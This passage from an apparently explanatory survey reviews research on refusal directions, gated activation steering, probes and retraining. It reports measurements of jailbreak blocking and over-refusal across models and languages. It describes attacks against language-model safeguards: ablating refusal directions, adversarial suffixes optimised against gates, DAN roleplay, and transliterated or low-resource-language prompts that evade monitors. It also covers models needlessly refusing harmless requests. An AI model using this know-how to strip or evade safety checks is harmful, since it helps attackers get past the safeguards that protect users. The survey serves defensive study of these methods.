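| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

A developer can also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. But the main test was easy because it included no jailbreaks and its harmless prompts were all everyday requests.

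Two later papers compared their own methods with CAST on jailbreaks. They got very different results, although they used the same three models, shared six of their seven attacks, and have several authors in common. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks blocked without steering and with CAST.

| Model | In the AdaSteer paper | In the AlphaSteer paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 → 63.4 | 48.0 → 80.6 |
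| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 → 42.0 | 20.6 → 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 34.1 | 24.7 → 73.0 |

(The AdaSteer paper prints 38.1 for unsteered Llama, but its seven results average 44.6.)

On one roleplay attack against Gemma, CAST blocked 8% of prompts in one paper and 91% in the other, so its performance must depend heavily on how the researchers set it up.

All three models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems with the setup that blocked more jailbreaks. Sheng and colleagues say this happened because the gate classified the problems as malicious. The same models still answered between 76% and 94% of XSTest's safe questions, so a test of over-refusal alone wouldn't have revealed the failure. Anyone who deploys a gate needs to test it on ordinary work such as mathematics and code, as well as on questions with alarming words.

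A gate can also be too strict. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that stronger steering barely helped when the gate was strict, because the gate usually blocked it. The effect was clearest in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters.

### Setting the strength for each prompt

An on-off gate steers every flagged prompt with the same strength, but some attacks need stronger steering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found that the further a jailbreak lies against the refusal direction, the more steering the model needs before it refuses, and that this relationship is nearly linear. Harmless prompts can lie far in that direction too, so *AdaSteer* also measures each prompt's position along a harmfulness direction.

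They compute both directions as differences in means:

r = (mean on harmful prompts the model refused) − (mean on harmful prompts it answered)

g = (mean on harmless prompts it answered) − (mean on harmful prompts it answered)

The second formula compares two groups of prompts that the model answered, so the difference should reflect harm rather than refusal. The "harmfulness direction" g points towards harmless prompts, despite its name.

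For a new prompt, AdaSteer subtracts the mean on answered harmful prompts from the activation, and projects the result onto r and g to get two positions, p and q. Each position determines the strength of one push:

refusal strength = a₁p + b₁

compliance strength = a₂q + b₂

x′ = x + (refusal strength) × r + (compliance strength) × c

Zhao, Guo and colleagues fitted a₁ and b₁ using harmful prompts that the model had answered, recording the steering strength needed to make it refuse each one. They fitted a₂ and b₂ in the same way on harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model had refused, then adjusted the settings on a small set of jailbreaks that they didn't use for testing.

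In Llama-3.1-8B, the AutoDAN prompts that the model had answered received an average refusal strength of 0.22 and an average compliance strength of 0.03. XSTest's safe questions averaged 0.08 for refusal and 0.32 for compliance.

According to the published formula, the compliance vector c is the projection of g onto r, so it lies along the refusal direction. AdaSteer therefore moves every activation along a single line, and the harmfulness direction only affects how far each one moves. This would explain why replacing c with the reversed refusal vector gave similar results.

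The second measurement still matters because, without the compliance push, Llama answered only 74.4% of the safe questions in XSTest and OKTest, instead of 97.8%. It blocked about as many jailbreaks either way.

### A learned map that leaves harmless prompts almost unchanged

AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues, has no explicit threshold. It multiplies each activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

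x′ = x + λΔx

The researchers choose Δ so that Δx is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They first find the directions along which the activations of many harmless prompts are all close to zero (approximately their null space), and build Δ so that it responds only to those directions. They then use a form of linear regression to fit Δx to r on harmful prompts.

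Suppose each activation has just two numbers. Harmless prompts have activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a typical harmful prompt has (4, 2). The second number is 0 for harmless prompts, so Δ ignores the first number and multiplies r by half of the second.

- The harmless prompts get 0 × r, so they don't change.
- The harmful prompt gets 1 × r, the full push.
- A borderline prompt at (4, 0.5) gets 0.25 × r.

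The protection covers only prompts that resemble the harmless sample. An unusual but harmless prompt at (3, 2) would also get the full push. Real activations also have at least a small component in almost every direction, so the researchers have to decide how small a component counts as zero.

The next table shows how AdaSteer and AlphaSteer changed each model. AdaSteer was tested on safe questions from XSTest and OKTest, and AlphaSteer only on those from XSTest. The last column compares the steered model's replies to everyday instructions with the unsteered model's, and 50% means they are equally good.

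| Method | Model | Jailbreaks blocked (%) | Safe questions answered (%) | Win rate against unsteered model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 → 91.9 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50.0 |
| AdaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 48.4 |
| AdaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 48.3 |
| AlphaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 91.9 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 48.1 |
| AlphaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 48.1 |
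| AlphaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 98.2 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 48.5 |

These results are much better than a constant push can give. AlphaSteer also changed accuracy on the two mathematics sets by no more than three points in any model. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked only 63% of attacks written in a cipher. Neither paper's main tests include an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

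### Switching on a more cautious output

SafeSwitch tries to predict whether the model is about to give a harmful answer. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, train one probe to estimate whether the request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply. They multiply the two:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

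If the first probe gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.3, the product is 0.285, and the method doesn't intervene because the model will probably refuse anyway. If the product is above 0.5, the method switches on a "refusal head" rather than pushing along the refusal direction. The refusal head is a set of weights added to the matrix that scores each possible next token. The researchers trained these weights on refusals with explanations, written by GPT-4.

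The system checks for a harmful answer after the model has generated three tokens, since the opening words help predict whether the model will comply. At that point, the combined probes had an F1 score above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares SafeSwitch with the same refusal head switched on for every prompt. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered, and the last three give the percentage of safe but alarming prompts answered.

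| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: always on | Harmful: SafeSwitch | Safe: original | Safe: always on | Safe: SafeSwitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

The gate kept most of the safety benefit and avoided about 70% of the added refusals in three of the models and about 55% in Yi. Still, the share of safe prompts that the models answered was 9 to 23.5 percentage points lower than before. Han and colleagues found that the gate wrongly flagged some questions about historical events and crime-themed games, and missed some harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

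The SORRY-Bench results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the refusal head's training data included refusals of requests from that collection. When the researchers trained the head only on another collection, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%. The refusals also became more useful, which these rates don't measure. In Llama, the share that explained the problem or offered an alternative rose from 33% to 70%.

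### One gate on four architectures

Researchers tested all the methods described so far on transformers, which use attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) mainly studies Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running state, updated at each token.

Their gate uses a linear probe to check the prompt once. If the probability of harm is above a threshold, the gate adds the refusal direction u at selected layers throughout the answer:

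y′ = y + αu

Here y is a layer's new output before it is added to the residual stream. The researchers don't repeat the check at each token, because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful and would keep triggering the push.

The tests covered three kinds of jailbreak, with 200 harmful prompts for each. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, persona roleplay gives it a character to play, and fictional framing presents the request as part of a story. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies.

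| Attack | Success without the gate (%) | Success with the gate (%) | 95% confidence interval with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix injection | 98.0 | 5.0 | 2.7–9.0 |
| Persona roleplay | 81.5 | 30.0 | 24.1–36.7 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 | 16.5 | 12.0–22.3 |

The model refused 12% of XSTest's safe questions both with gated steering and with no steering. When every prompt was steered equally, it refused 86%. This is the clearest recent measurement of how much over-refusal a gate prevents, although the XSTest figure is optimistic because the probe was trained on data from the same distribution.

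The constant push had exactly the same attack success rates as the gated one. This suggests that the probe flagged nearly every attack, and that the remaining roleplay attacks succeeded because the push was too weak. Adding a second direction that suppressed the persona lowered the success rate of roleplay attacks to 17.5%, but this didn't work on the other architectures the researchers tried.

The result depends on where researchers compute the refusal direction. When Bosco and Srinivasan computed it from the layers' new outputs, it worked equally well whether they added it to those outputs or to the residual stream. When they computed it from the residual stream, steering at their usual strength made Falcon-Mamba's replies repetitive. Their version of CAST had this problem. Its attack success rate was 100%, but fewer than one in ten replies were coherent, so that rate is a poor measure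 of how much harmful help an attacker would get.

They also tested the gate against prefix injection on other architectures, computing a separate refusal direction for each model. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 14% in Mistral-7B and from 25% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, both transformers. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, it fell only from 47.5% to 27.5%. In Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with a state-space design, it fell from 31.7% to zero or 5%, depending on which part of the model they steered.

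### Moving the direction between architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan also asked whether these models represent refusal in the same way. They ran the same prompts through two models and looked for the rotation that best aligned one model's activations with the other's. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles the same, so a good fit is better evidence of shared structure than a good fit from a more flexible mapping, which could reshape the first model's activations to match the second's even if the two had little in common.

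They then rotated one model's refusal direction into another model and removed it. If the rotated direction was the second model's refusal direction, removing it should make that model answer more harmful requests. As a control, they mapped a random direction in the same way and removed that instead. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Source → target | Before | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
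| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama → RWKV-6 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama → Zamba2, state-space part | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama → Zamba2, attention part | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, so the direction from Llama worked just as well. This is strong evidence that the two models share a refusal direction, up to a rotation. The RWKV-6 result is weaker evidence, because removing a random direction also stopped many refusals, and the effect in Zamba2's attention part was too small to be conclusive.

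Transferring a direction from another model could help a developer who has few labelled prompts for a new model. In a test on a category of harm absent from the labelled prompts, a direction transferred from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba at a 5% false-alarm rate. A direction computed in Falcon-Mamba itself from the same small number of labels caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared when the labelled prompts included the categories being tested.

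### How the gate limits the whole system

For a gate that leaves unflagged prompts alone, two formulas give the final error rates:

attack success = (1 − T) × m + T × s

over-refusal = (1 − F) × b + F × q

T is the share of attacks the gate flags, m is the success rate of the attacks it misses, and s is the success rate of flagged attacks after the push. F is the false-alarm rate, b is the share of unflagged harmless prompts that the model refuses, and q is the share of flagged harmless prompts that it refuses after the push.

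Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and that T is 90%, m is 80%, s is 5%, F is 5%, b is 10% and q is 90%.

- The gate misses 100 attacks, and 80 of them succeed. It catches 900, and 45 of those still succeed. The attack success rate is 12.5%.
- The gate wrongly flags 50 harmless prompts, and the model refuses 45 of them. It also refuses 95 of the other 950. The over-refusal rate is 14%.

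A perfect push would stop the 45 flagged attacks that still succeed, but not the 80 that the gate missed, so the attack success rate can't fall below 8% unless the gate catches more attacks. A more sensitive threshold would do that but would also cause more false alarms, and few detectors have been shown to catch most jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Methods that vary the steering strength smoothly have a similar limit, because they calculate it from the prompt's activations. If an attack and a harmless question have the same activations, these methods steer the model the same way for both.

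An attacker who knows about the gate will therefore try to get past the detector. Bosco and Srinivasan found that an adversarial suffix optimised against the constant push failed, but one optimised against the gated system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. The probe did better on Falcon-Mamba, where it flagged all 100 prompts optimised against it and only 1% succeeded. On RWKV-6, however, wrapping harmful prompts in the well-known DAN roleplay cut the detection rate from 100% to zero.

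False alarms also limit the system. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and the gated model refused 46.3% of all the harmless prompts. The researchers also tried a much simpler system, which sent a fixed refusal whenever the same probe flagged a prompt. It refused 47.5% of the harmless prompts, and they concluded that their gate was no better as a defence than this simpler system.

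A provider that only wants to block attacks may not need steering if it has a good detector, because it can return a fixed message whenever the detector flags a prompt. Steering is more useful for over-refusal, since a fixed message can't make a model answer a harmless question that it would otherwise refuse. SCANS cut Llama-2-7B's false refusals on XSTest from 145 to 23, but the model also began to answer unsafe questions. Further reducing both false refusals and unsafe answers would take a more accurate way to decide which prompts to steer.

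## How well do these methods carry over to other models, languages and kinds of task?

Researchers built most of these detectors and edits using short English requests and models that answer without reasoning first. The refusal direction still controls refusal in other languages, but a harmful prompt in a language with little training data may produce too weak a signal for a monitor to detect. Some newer models seem to spread refusal over several directions, and models that write out their reasoning before answering can switch from refusing to complying as they reason. This evidence comes mostly from open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. Most of the experiments tried to stop models from refusing harmful requests rather than testing detectors or fixes for over-refusal, so many of the lessons for defenders are inferences.

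### Other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They gave each model 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard to judge them. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the unedited models answered, for seven of the languages.

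| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Ablating the direction computed from English prompts made the models answer harmful requests far more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in nearly all the languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

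So one direction works for steering in many languages. But the compliance rates cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless questions the model would refuse under the same steering. They also don't show whether a false-refusal vector computed from English prompts would reduce over-refusal in German or Thai.

A monitor also needs the prompt itself to produce a high projection, and Wang and colleagues found signs that this often fails in languages other than English. At the layer where they extracted the direction, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters in other languages. In Llama, the silhouette score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. They attribute jailbreaks in other languages to this weaker separation. However, the score is a poor predictor of how often a model answers harmful requests in a particular language.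 Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, but Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

*Minionese* is a harder test. It covers 18 languages in four tiers, from those with the most training data to those with the least, and pairs 385 harmful AdvBench prompts with harmless ones of the same length and structure. Besides plain translation, it has three other ways of disguising a prompt:

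- Code-switching translates only the words that make the request harmful and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the whole prompt and then writes it in a different script.
- Translationese translates the prompt, translates it back into English, and translates it again.

Plain translation succeeded on about 8% of harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B for the top tier and on more than 70% for the lower two, including all the prompts in Yoruba. Transliteration broke the pattern. It succeeded on 97% of Chinese prompts in Llama, although Chinese is in the top tier. (These rates count any coherent reply that WildGuard didn't label a refusal, so they include some useless answers.)

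*Minionese* offers the explanation that harmful prompts in the weaker languages don't project far enough onto the English refusal direction to trigger refusal, even though the model can still refuse in those languages. This fits the steering results, since adding the direction supplies the signal that a harmful Yoruba prompt fails to produce.

The benchmark's measurements allow a rough estimate of what a monitor would miss. The researchers optimised a direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in English and in the other languages, then measured the gap between the two groups along it.

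| Model | Gap in English | Gap in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Suppose a defender sets the threshold halfway between the average projections of harmless and harmful English prompts, and that harmless prompts have the same average projection in every language. In Llama, the threshold would be 1.4 above the harmless average. A typical harmful prompt in another language would be only 0.75 above that average, so the monitor would probably miss most such prompts. In Aya and Qwen, a typical harmful prompt in another language would be only slightly above the threshold. In the lowest tier, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was close to zero in all three models.

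A detector trained in the language it monitors could do much better. Probes trained separately for each language had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, even in languages where many attacks succeeded. The model's activations in these languages contain information about harm, but along directions that English prompts don't reveal. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they fell close to chance in the late layers.

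A gate that relied on the English projection would have this weakness too. It would rarely switch on the push towards refusal in Hindi, even though the push might work well enough there.

### More than one refusal direction

A difference in means always gives one vector per layer and token, however many directions the model uses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it would make the model answer harmful ones while barely changing its answers to harmless ones.

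They then optimised several vectors at once, all at right angles to each other, and required every mixture of them to control refusal too. The set of mixtures is called a concept cone:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is at least 0 and at least one is positive

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The λs can't be negative because reversing one of the vectors would push the model away from refusal.

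Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, ablating a direction sampled from the cone more often had little effect. Ablation lost effectiveness more slowly in the larger Qwen models, so refusal may involve more directions as models grow.

They didn't test a detector. The implications of their result for a monitor depend on how an attack works. Suppose a model refuses when either of two projections is above 3, and the monitor measures only the first.

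- A request scores (5, 5), and an attack lowers the second number to 1. The model still refuses, and the monitor still flags the prompt.
- A request scores (1, 5), so the model refuses it because of the second direction alone. An attack lowers the 5 to 1, and the model complies. The monitor has read 1 all along.

A monitor that watches one refusal direction may miss jailbreaks for requests whose refusal depends little on that direction. Such attacks look feasible, since Wollschläger and colleagues jailbroke a model 36% of the time with adversarial suffixes optimised to suppress a second direction, largely independent of the usual one. Monitoring several directions, or training a probe on the full activation, should reduce the risk.

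They also found that, in Gemma-2-2B, ablating a vector at right angles to the refusal direction still weakened the refusal direction in later layers. The layers in between aren't linear, so two directions at right angles in one layer can affect each other in later ones. This matters for over-refusal because orthogonalised ablation relies on right angles to spare justified refusals.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose representational independence, a stricter condition than the right-angle rule. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They penalised violations of this condition during optimisation and found several directions that approximately satisfy it. They did not apply it to a false-refusal vector, but it would be a natural replacement for the right-angle rule.

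Optimised directions also had milder side effects. Ablating the ordinary direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. On XSTest, the optimised direction produced more refusals of harmful requests at the same level of over-refusal.

A later forum study, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports that removing one direction is no longer enough to suppress refusal in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but removing several is. The study grouped about 1,270 harmful prompts by topic, computed a difference in means for each group, and kept the vectors that were least alike. Removing these vectors from the weights made the models answer more harmful requests, and larger models needed more directions removed.

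The evidence for separate topic directions is weaker than the evidence that removing several vectors works. The prompts fell into 74 topics, with about 17 prompts each, and vectors computed from so few examples differ a good deal by chance. The single-direction result also depends on the method. The author left the embedding matrix and the first three layers unedited, so some of the direction could remain. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* eliminated refusals in Qwen3-8B with one direction, at a much higher strength.

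Using more directions can make steering less reliable in other languages. *Minionese* fitted five-dimensional cones and found that only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts outside English. Along the other four, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was near zero or negative, so a defender who steers along all five could strengthen refusal in English while weakening it in Japanese or Arabic.

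### Training on varied refusals

The way developers write the refusals in their training data may affect how concentrated refusal is. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with public checkpoints from several stages of training.

The measure of concentration is stable rank. Take the activation for each harmful prompt, subtract the average activation for harmless prompts, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure its size along a series of perpendicular directions, largest first. Then:

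stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If the singular values are 10, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 105/100 = 1.05, and one direction accounts for 95% of the sum of squares. If they are 10, 8 and 6, the stable rank is 200/100 = 2, and the main direction accounts for half. In OLMo the stable ranks were mostly between 1 and 3, so refusal was quite concentrated in a few directions.

Labunets traces this to the first word of each refusal. Refusals in training data tend to begin alike, so each training example pushes the activations in a similar direction. If we represent each refusal only by its first token, the stable rank of the training targets is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half of them do, and 16 if the refusals are split evenly among sixteen first tokens.

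To test the effect, Labunets taught copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies started with similar refusal rates. Copies trained with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals.

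This would protect an open model against people who want to remove its refusals. It would probably also make some constructive uses harder, although Labunets tested only the attack. A defender who ablates one false-refusal vector would face the same obstacle as the attacker, because over-refusals would also depend on several directions. A monitor that reads one projection would lose part of the signal, about half of it in the second example above. A probe trained on the whole activation should lose less. Adding a direction to cause refusal might be affected least, since the defender can trigger refusal without finding every direction that contributes to it.

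In the same study, refusal directions computed after the first stage of instruction training stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages, which is encouraging for anyone who maintains a detector across several versions of a model. However, this result comes from one small model, and its base version had no working refusal direction. Across different architectures, a direction needs at least a rotation before it can transfer.

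### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words or more, before their answer. This lets them choose between refusing and complying later than an ordinary chat model, which has to choose by the end of the prompt.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models: DeepSeek-R1's distilled versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed, so part of the decision whether to refuse happens during the reasoning.

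A model's opening sentence sometimes determines whether it complies with a harmful request. When the distilled Llama was asked to teach identity theft, its compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 if it began by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and zero if it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The prompt and its activations were the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the prompt can still judge whether the request is harmful, but it can't predict whether the model will comply.

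Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from an activation and applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain of thought. In models with weak safety training, the probe's score rose, levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

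The standard detector reads the last token before the answer, where the signal is weakest in a poorly aligned reasoning model. A monitor that also reads activations from the middle of the reasoning should catch more jailbreaks, but it has to wait for the model to write that reasoning.

Like earlier detectors, the probe may partly measure dangerous subject matter, because its examples of refusals came from AdvBench and its examples of ordinary answers came from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. A chain of thought about bombs would then score high whether or not the model was about to refuse. There is stronger evidence for the drop in score at the closing template. Yin and colleagues found a few attention heads that lower the score there, and switching off 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%.

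Steering also gets harder. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the distilled Llama away from refusal on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests it had refused, under different conditions for the reasoning.

| Steering direction computed at | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | Original | 0 |
| End of the instruction | Original | 39 |
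| End of the reasoning | Original | 43 |
| End of the instruction | Removed | 70 |
| End of the instruction | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
| No steering | Reused from the steered run | 48 |

When the original reasoning was kept, steering changed fewer than half of the refusals. That reasoning came from runs in which the model refused, so it still contained arguments for refusal. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, nearly all the refusals disappeared. The new reasoning has some of this effect by itself, since the model still complied 48% of the time after steering stopped (last row).

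Removing the reasoning made this model more compliant, whereas Yin and colleagues found that cutting it short made poorly aligned models refuse more. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused after reasoning, so the reasoning they removed had favoured refusal. The models in Yin and colleagues' study often complied after reasoning, so cutting it short removed text that led to compliance.

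For over-refusal, these results suggest steering while the model reasons, not only when it starts its answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give some support for this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They steered Qwen3-4B while it reasoned, and the effects were nearly the same as with reasoning switched off (correlations of 0.93 and 0.94).

The side effects may be larger, though. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that full ablation of a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four of their models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. A 30% drop would take a model from solving 80% of the problems to solving 56%. A narrower edit may do less damage, since orthogonalised ablation barely lowered the Qwen3 models' MATH scores.

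Researchers also need better ways to count refusals in these models. Yang and colleagues compared phrase matching with human labels on 50 replies and found that phrase matching recognised only 36% of the refusals. *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* also describes the opposite problem. Qwen3-8B sometimes refused at first and then supplied harmful content thousands of tokens later, so a test that cuts the reply short would record a refusal.

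### Other reasons for declining

A model can also refuse because a question is unclear or because it doesn't know the answer. Users generally want those refusals, so a fix for over-refusal shouldn't remove them.

Itai and colleagues computed a direction for each of these two reasons and a third for safety. They built pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in one slot. For ambiguity, one prompt asked when the film Casino Royale came out, without saying which of the several films it meant, and the other asked when the 2006 film came out. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. Each direction is the difference in means over 64 pairs.

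In Qwen3-4B, the directions had low cosine similarity, at 0.16 between unclear questions and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 between unclear questions and safety. This is useful for a monitor, because a vague but harmless question shouldn't project strongly onto the safety direction merely because the model is about to ask for clarification.

Steering was less selective than we would expect from these numbers. Subtracting the direction for unclear questions barely affected safety refusals, but steering along the safety direction changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons. In one example, the researchers asked who played an invented character in a real film. The unedited model didn't recall the character, but after they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

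An edit meant to stop needless refusals could also make a model invent answers to questions it can't answer, and tests that count only compliance would score those answers as successes. Something similar may have contributed to the lower TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues found after ablation, though their experiments don't separate it from other causes. A provider who edits a model should test it on unanswerable questions as well as on XSTest and OR-Bench.

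Joad and colleagues found more separation between safety refusals and other refusals. When they ablated a safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, asked for something it can't do, or treated it as a person. Itai and colleagues saw safety refusals overlap with refusals due to missing knowledge, which these categories don't isolate, so the two results may not conflict.

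Directions computed from the template pairs had larger effects in both modes of Qwen3-4B than those computed from separately collected sets such as AdvBench and Alpaca. One likely reason is that the two prompts in a pair have the same form, so they differ less in writing style. But the researchers tested the directions on pairs built in the same way, so some of the advantage could disappear on real questions. Over-refusal also varies with the task, and these short questions don't cover that variation.

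### Conversations, agents and closed models

The studies of languages, cones, refusal wording and reasoning all used single requests. In a long conversation, harm can build up over many turns that aren't alarming individually, and it isn't clear which token a monitor should read. The Crescendo experiment on Phi-3 Mini is a partial exception, but the steering that stopped some attacks also substantially increased false refusals and reduced accuracy.

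These studies also didn't cover models that use tools. An agent may encounter a harmful instruction in a web page or file rather than in the user's request. It may also act by running a command instead of writing a reply that could begin with an apology. Directions computed from harmful questions and written refusals might carry over to agents, but results on chat prompts can't establish that they do.

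The evidence also doesn't cover the largest closed models. Yamaguchi and colleagues say they didn't test any, and Yang and colleagues point out that proprietary models don't show their reasoning unaltered, so outside researchers can't run experiments like theirs. The companies that run those models would have to repeat the basic measurements, including which layer to use and how many directions matter, before relying on any threshold or steering strength from an 8-billion-parameter model.

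## How does this compare with retraining the model or using a trained classifier?

Steering and ablation change a model's activations without any training. A provider could instead retrain the model, using the refusal direction as a guide, or leave the model unchanged and train a classifier on its activations. Researchers have tried the retraining methods on open models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and some of the methods reduced both jailbreaks and over-refusal. The evidence from the large commercial models Claude and Gemini is about trained classifiers.

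### Retraining to reduce over-refusal

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, retrain a single layer so that harmless prompts produce less of the refusal direction and harmful prompts produce more. Their method, ACTOR, needs labelled prompts but no written replies. For each prompt, it takes the activation a at the last token and sets a target:

target = a − α(a · u)u for harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts

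target = a + α(a · u)u for harmful prompts

Here u is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Suppose u is (1, 0), α is 0.5 and a prompt's activation is (4, 3). The target is (2, 3) if the prompt is harmless and (6, 3) if it is harmful. Training adjusts the layer's weights to bring the activation closer to its target. The method recomputes the direction as the model changes.

The first formula is the same as partial ablation. The second distinguishes this method from partial ablation because it requires the layer to learn to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, without a separate gate.

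Dabas and colleagues measured how much of the refusal vector they had to subtract before Llama-2-7B would answer each over-refused prompt. Prompts with larger projections tended to need more subtracted, but the correlation was only 0.63, so the projection explains about 40% of the variation. They then made the training target depend on the projection. When they trained the model to shift every prompt by the same amount, it produced nonsense.

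Training Llama-2-7B with ACTOR took 4 minutes on an H100 processor, while ordinary fine-tuning on written replies took 15 minutes. The table compares ACTOR with other methods, using GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the average percentage of harmless prompts answered across five over-refusal test sets, then the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests refused.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
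| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 61.5 / 99.6 | 71.8 / 94.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 / 99.0 | 72.5 / 94.2 |
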